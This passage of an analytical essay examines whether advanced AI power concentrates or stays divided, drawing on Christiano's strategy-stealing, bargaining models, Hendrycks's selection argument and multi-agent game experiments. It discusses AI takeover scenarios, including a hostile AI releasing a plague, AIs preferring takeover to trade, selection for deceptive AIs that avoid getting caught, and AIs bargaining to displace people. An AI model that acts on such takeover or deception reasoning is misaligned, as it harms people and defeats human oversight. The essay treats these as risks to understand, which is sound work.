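| Changing values | Later generations may want different things | Much less worrying than other kinds of change in values |
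| Institutions | Effective organisations may be easier to build around some goals than others | Real, but less serious than alignment |
| Human fragility | People need a habitable planet, and a hostile AI could release a plague | Extreme protection would work, but people would dislike it |
| Manipulation | Changing what a person wants also redirects the AI that serves that person | Avoidable, but isolation is costly |
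| Uneven persuasion | Simple ideologies may be easier to sell than subtle values | More important than manipulation of an AI's owner |
| Threats | A small group may threaten to destroy everything | Could be a big deal |
| Recklessness | Some actors don't mind risking disaster | Probably not a big deal |
| Coordination | AIs with clearly defined goals may find it easier to unite | Probably manageable |
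| Simulations | Civilisations inside simulations might also matter | Strange, with no obvious effect |
| Other preferences | People also spend resources on enjoying the present | Probably small |

The last problem could be larger than Christiano suggests. He gives the example of an AI that devotes all its resources to influencing the future while people devote a tenth of theirs, and estimates that the AI's influence might rise from 1 percent to about 10 percent. He treats this as a one-time gain. But if the AI reinvests a larger share of its income than people do every year, its wealth keeps growing faster than theirs. If investments earn 10 percent a year, and the AI reinvests all of its income while people reinvest half, the AI would go from 1 percent of the wealth to half of it in about 99 years. As Christiano points out, the majority could take some of this back by taxing savers.

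Threats and recklessness matter because both sides can lose. Suppose two equally strong groups, A and B, can each try to seize power, and any attempt has a 40 percent chance of destroying both. A values its own victory at 3 and B's at 2. B values its own victory at 3 and A's at 0. Both value destruction at 0. If A makes an attempt, its expected value is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If A waits, B will make an attempt, because B expects 1.8 from trying now and only 1.5 from an even chance of winning later. A's expected value is then 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If A surrenders, it gets 2. So A surrenders to a rival that is no stronger, because trying to seize power, as B would, is worse by A's own values.

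Some strategies also work better for large groups, so a minority can't copy them with equal success. One example is cooperating mainly with people who share your values. In the lag-attack-defence model, a follower also can't copy a first strike that has already disabled it. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, adds that people may be unable to understand an AI's subtler plans well enough to copy them. Christiano answers that they wouldn't have to, because they could ask their own AI to gather resources and keep them in control. That answer depends on a solution to the first problem in the table.

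A large majority can also stop a minority directly. Strategy-stealing makes coexistence more likely between AI powers of similar size, but it helps a small developer much less against a far larger one.

### Bargains that turn several powers into one

Unlike two species competing for an island, AI powers could agree to divide the gains from AI instead of fighting over them. Suppose two powers, A and B, are competing for resources worth 100. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, leaving 80 for the winner. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to A and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to B. Any division that gives A more than 48 and B more than 32 is better for both, such as 58 and 42.

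The deal may still fail if power is shifting. If A expects to have a 90 percent chance of winning next year, it could then get 72 by fighting, so it would leave B no more than 28, which is less than the 32 B can get by fighting now. Unless A can commit not to use its future strength, B has a reason to start a war now, even though both sides would prefer to avoid one.

AI systems might be better than governments at making agreements that will be kept. Yudkowsky mentions agreements that the parties enforce by examining each other's source code or by continuous monitoring. Rival AIs might also work together to build a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals, weighted by each rival's strength. Verification would be difficult, because each side would have to know that the code it inspected was the code that was running and that its rival had no hidden copies.

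If such a merger succeeded, several powers would act as one without any of them being eliminated. The merged power would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, although its goals would be a compromise. Mergers have happened in biology too. The mitochondria in our cells, for example, descend from free-living bacteria. But such mergers are rare and took many generations of evolution, whereas AI powers could merge on purpose.

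An actor with a decisive advantage may see no reason to bargain. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an AI that values trade at 10 and taking over at 1,000. In his example, takeover is certain to succeed and the AI wants as many resources as possible. An AI that was content with less, or saw a serious chance of failure, might prefer to trade.

Bargaining doesn't always preserve shares, as Christiano's example of a threat shows. If 1 percent of agents can credibly threaten to destroy the world, they may be able to demand half of it. The other 99 percent can't credibly make the same threat if they care too much about the world to carry it out.

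### AIs against people, and AIs against each other

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will shape AI whatever its designers intend. His alarming conclusion doesn't require a single winner. Natural selection needs variation, a way for new versions to inherit traits from old ones, and differences in how well the versions spread. AI systems can have all three. Companies use different models for different tasks, develop new versions from old ones, and keep the versions that perform best.

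He then argues that selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps an AI spread at the expense of people. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will feel pressure to copy it. Businesses and armies that keep people in charge of every decision will fall behind those that don't. The AIs that gain the most influence may therefore be deceptive and hungry for power, even if nobody intended this.

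AIs could also evolve much faster than animals. Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions of generations might pass within a human lifetime. This probably overstates the speed of selection, because selection acts on a difference between two versions only if it affects which one people keep. Suppose ruthless agents start at 1 percent of the total and their ratio to the others grows by 5 percent in each round of selection. They need about 94 rounds to make up half the total. That takes about 24 years if companies judge results every three months, however quickly they can edit the code, and about three months if they judge results daily.

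The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that AI development looks more like the breeding of domestic animals than like natural selection. People decide which systems to copy, and they may prefer obedient ones, as dog breeders have. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. Their objection is strongest if obedience makes AIs only slightly less useful, because customers would then have no reason to give it up, and weaker if ruthless agents earn more and their misconduct is hard to detect. Hendrycks himself thinks people could counteract selection by designing AIs' motivations carefully, limiting what they can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

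Hendrycks and his co-authors compared AIs to invasive species. Their comparison applies to whether AIs as a group might displace people, but not to whether one AI would displace the others. In New Zealand, rats, cats and stoats have all eaten native birds, and none of these predators had to eliminate the other two first. Several AIs could similarly displace people while competing with each other, and they might do so by striking a bargain that left people out.

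Hendrycks's argument relies on competition, so showing that AI power will stay divided does not answer it. In his hopeful scenario, which he considers highly improbable, one responsible laboratory dominates the market and shapes nearly all advanced AI. A single winner could protect people from the selection that competition produces, but it could also harm them with nobody left to stop it.

Having several AIs could still be safer, since some might side with people. If each of ten AIs had an independent 10 percent chance of sharing human values, there would be about a 65 percent chance that at least one did, compared with 10 percent for a single dominant AI. The chances may not be independent if developers train their systems in similar ways, and one friendly AI out of ten might have little influence over the others.

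Copying makes it especially easy to confuse the spread of one design with one AI gaining control. Hendrycks expects companies with weaker designs to copy stronger ones, so every company could end up using the same design while still controlling its own copies. Whether that counts as one AI winning depends on whether the copies act together or serve the different people who run them.

### Experiments with competing AI agents

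In a 2025 study, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli put language model agents into populations of 24 to 200 and paired them at random. In each round, both members of a pair picked a name from the same list and earned a reward if their choices matched. Each agent could remember only its own recent rounds, but the populations still settled on a shared name.

The researchers then introduced a minority of agents that always used a different name. If this minority was large enough, the whole population switched to its name. The size required depended on the model and the established name. A newcomer with a rare name loses almost every round, so ordinary selection would remove it. The committed agents succeeded because they kept accepting those losses until others joined them, as a company does when it gives away a new platform.

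Also in 2025, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in evolutionary tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Successful strategies gained more copies in the next phase. The models competed against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies its opponent's last move. The models consistently survived and sometimes spread. Google's exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even in hostile conditions and did badly there as a result.

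Payne and Alloui-Cros varied how likely each match was to end after any given round. A standard calculation shows how that chance affects whether a rare strategy can spread. Suppose two players who cooperate score 3 points each per round, two who cheat score 1 each, and a player who cheats a cooperator scores 5 while the cooperator scores 0. If each round has a 10 percent chance of being the last, tit-for-tat can invade a population of constant cheaters once it makes up about 6 percent of the players. If the chance is 25 percent, it must make up 20 percent of the players, and if the chance is 75 percent, it can't invade at all.

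Agents in these experiments couldn't improve themselves, seize each other's resources or merge, so the results help explain how cooperation and conventions spread but are weak evidence about whether one AI could take over. They suggest that the same model can thrive or fail depending on how long its rivals expect to deal with each other. Rival AI powers that expect many more years of trade have a reason to cooperate, but they would lose that reason if they believed one of them was about to win.
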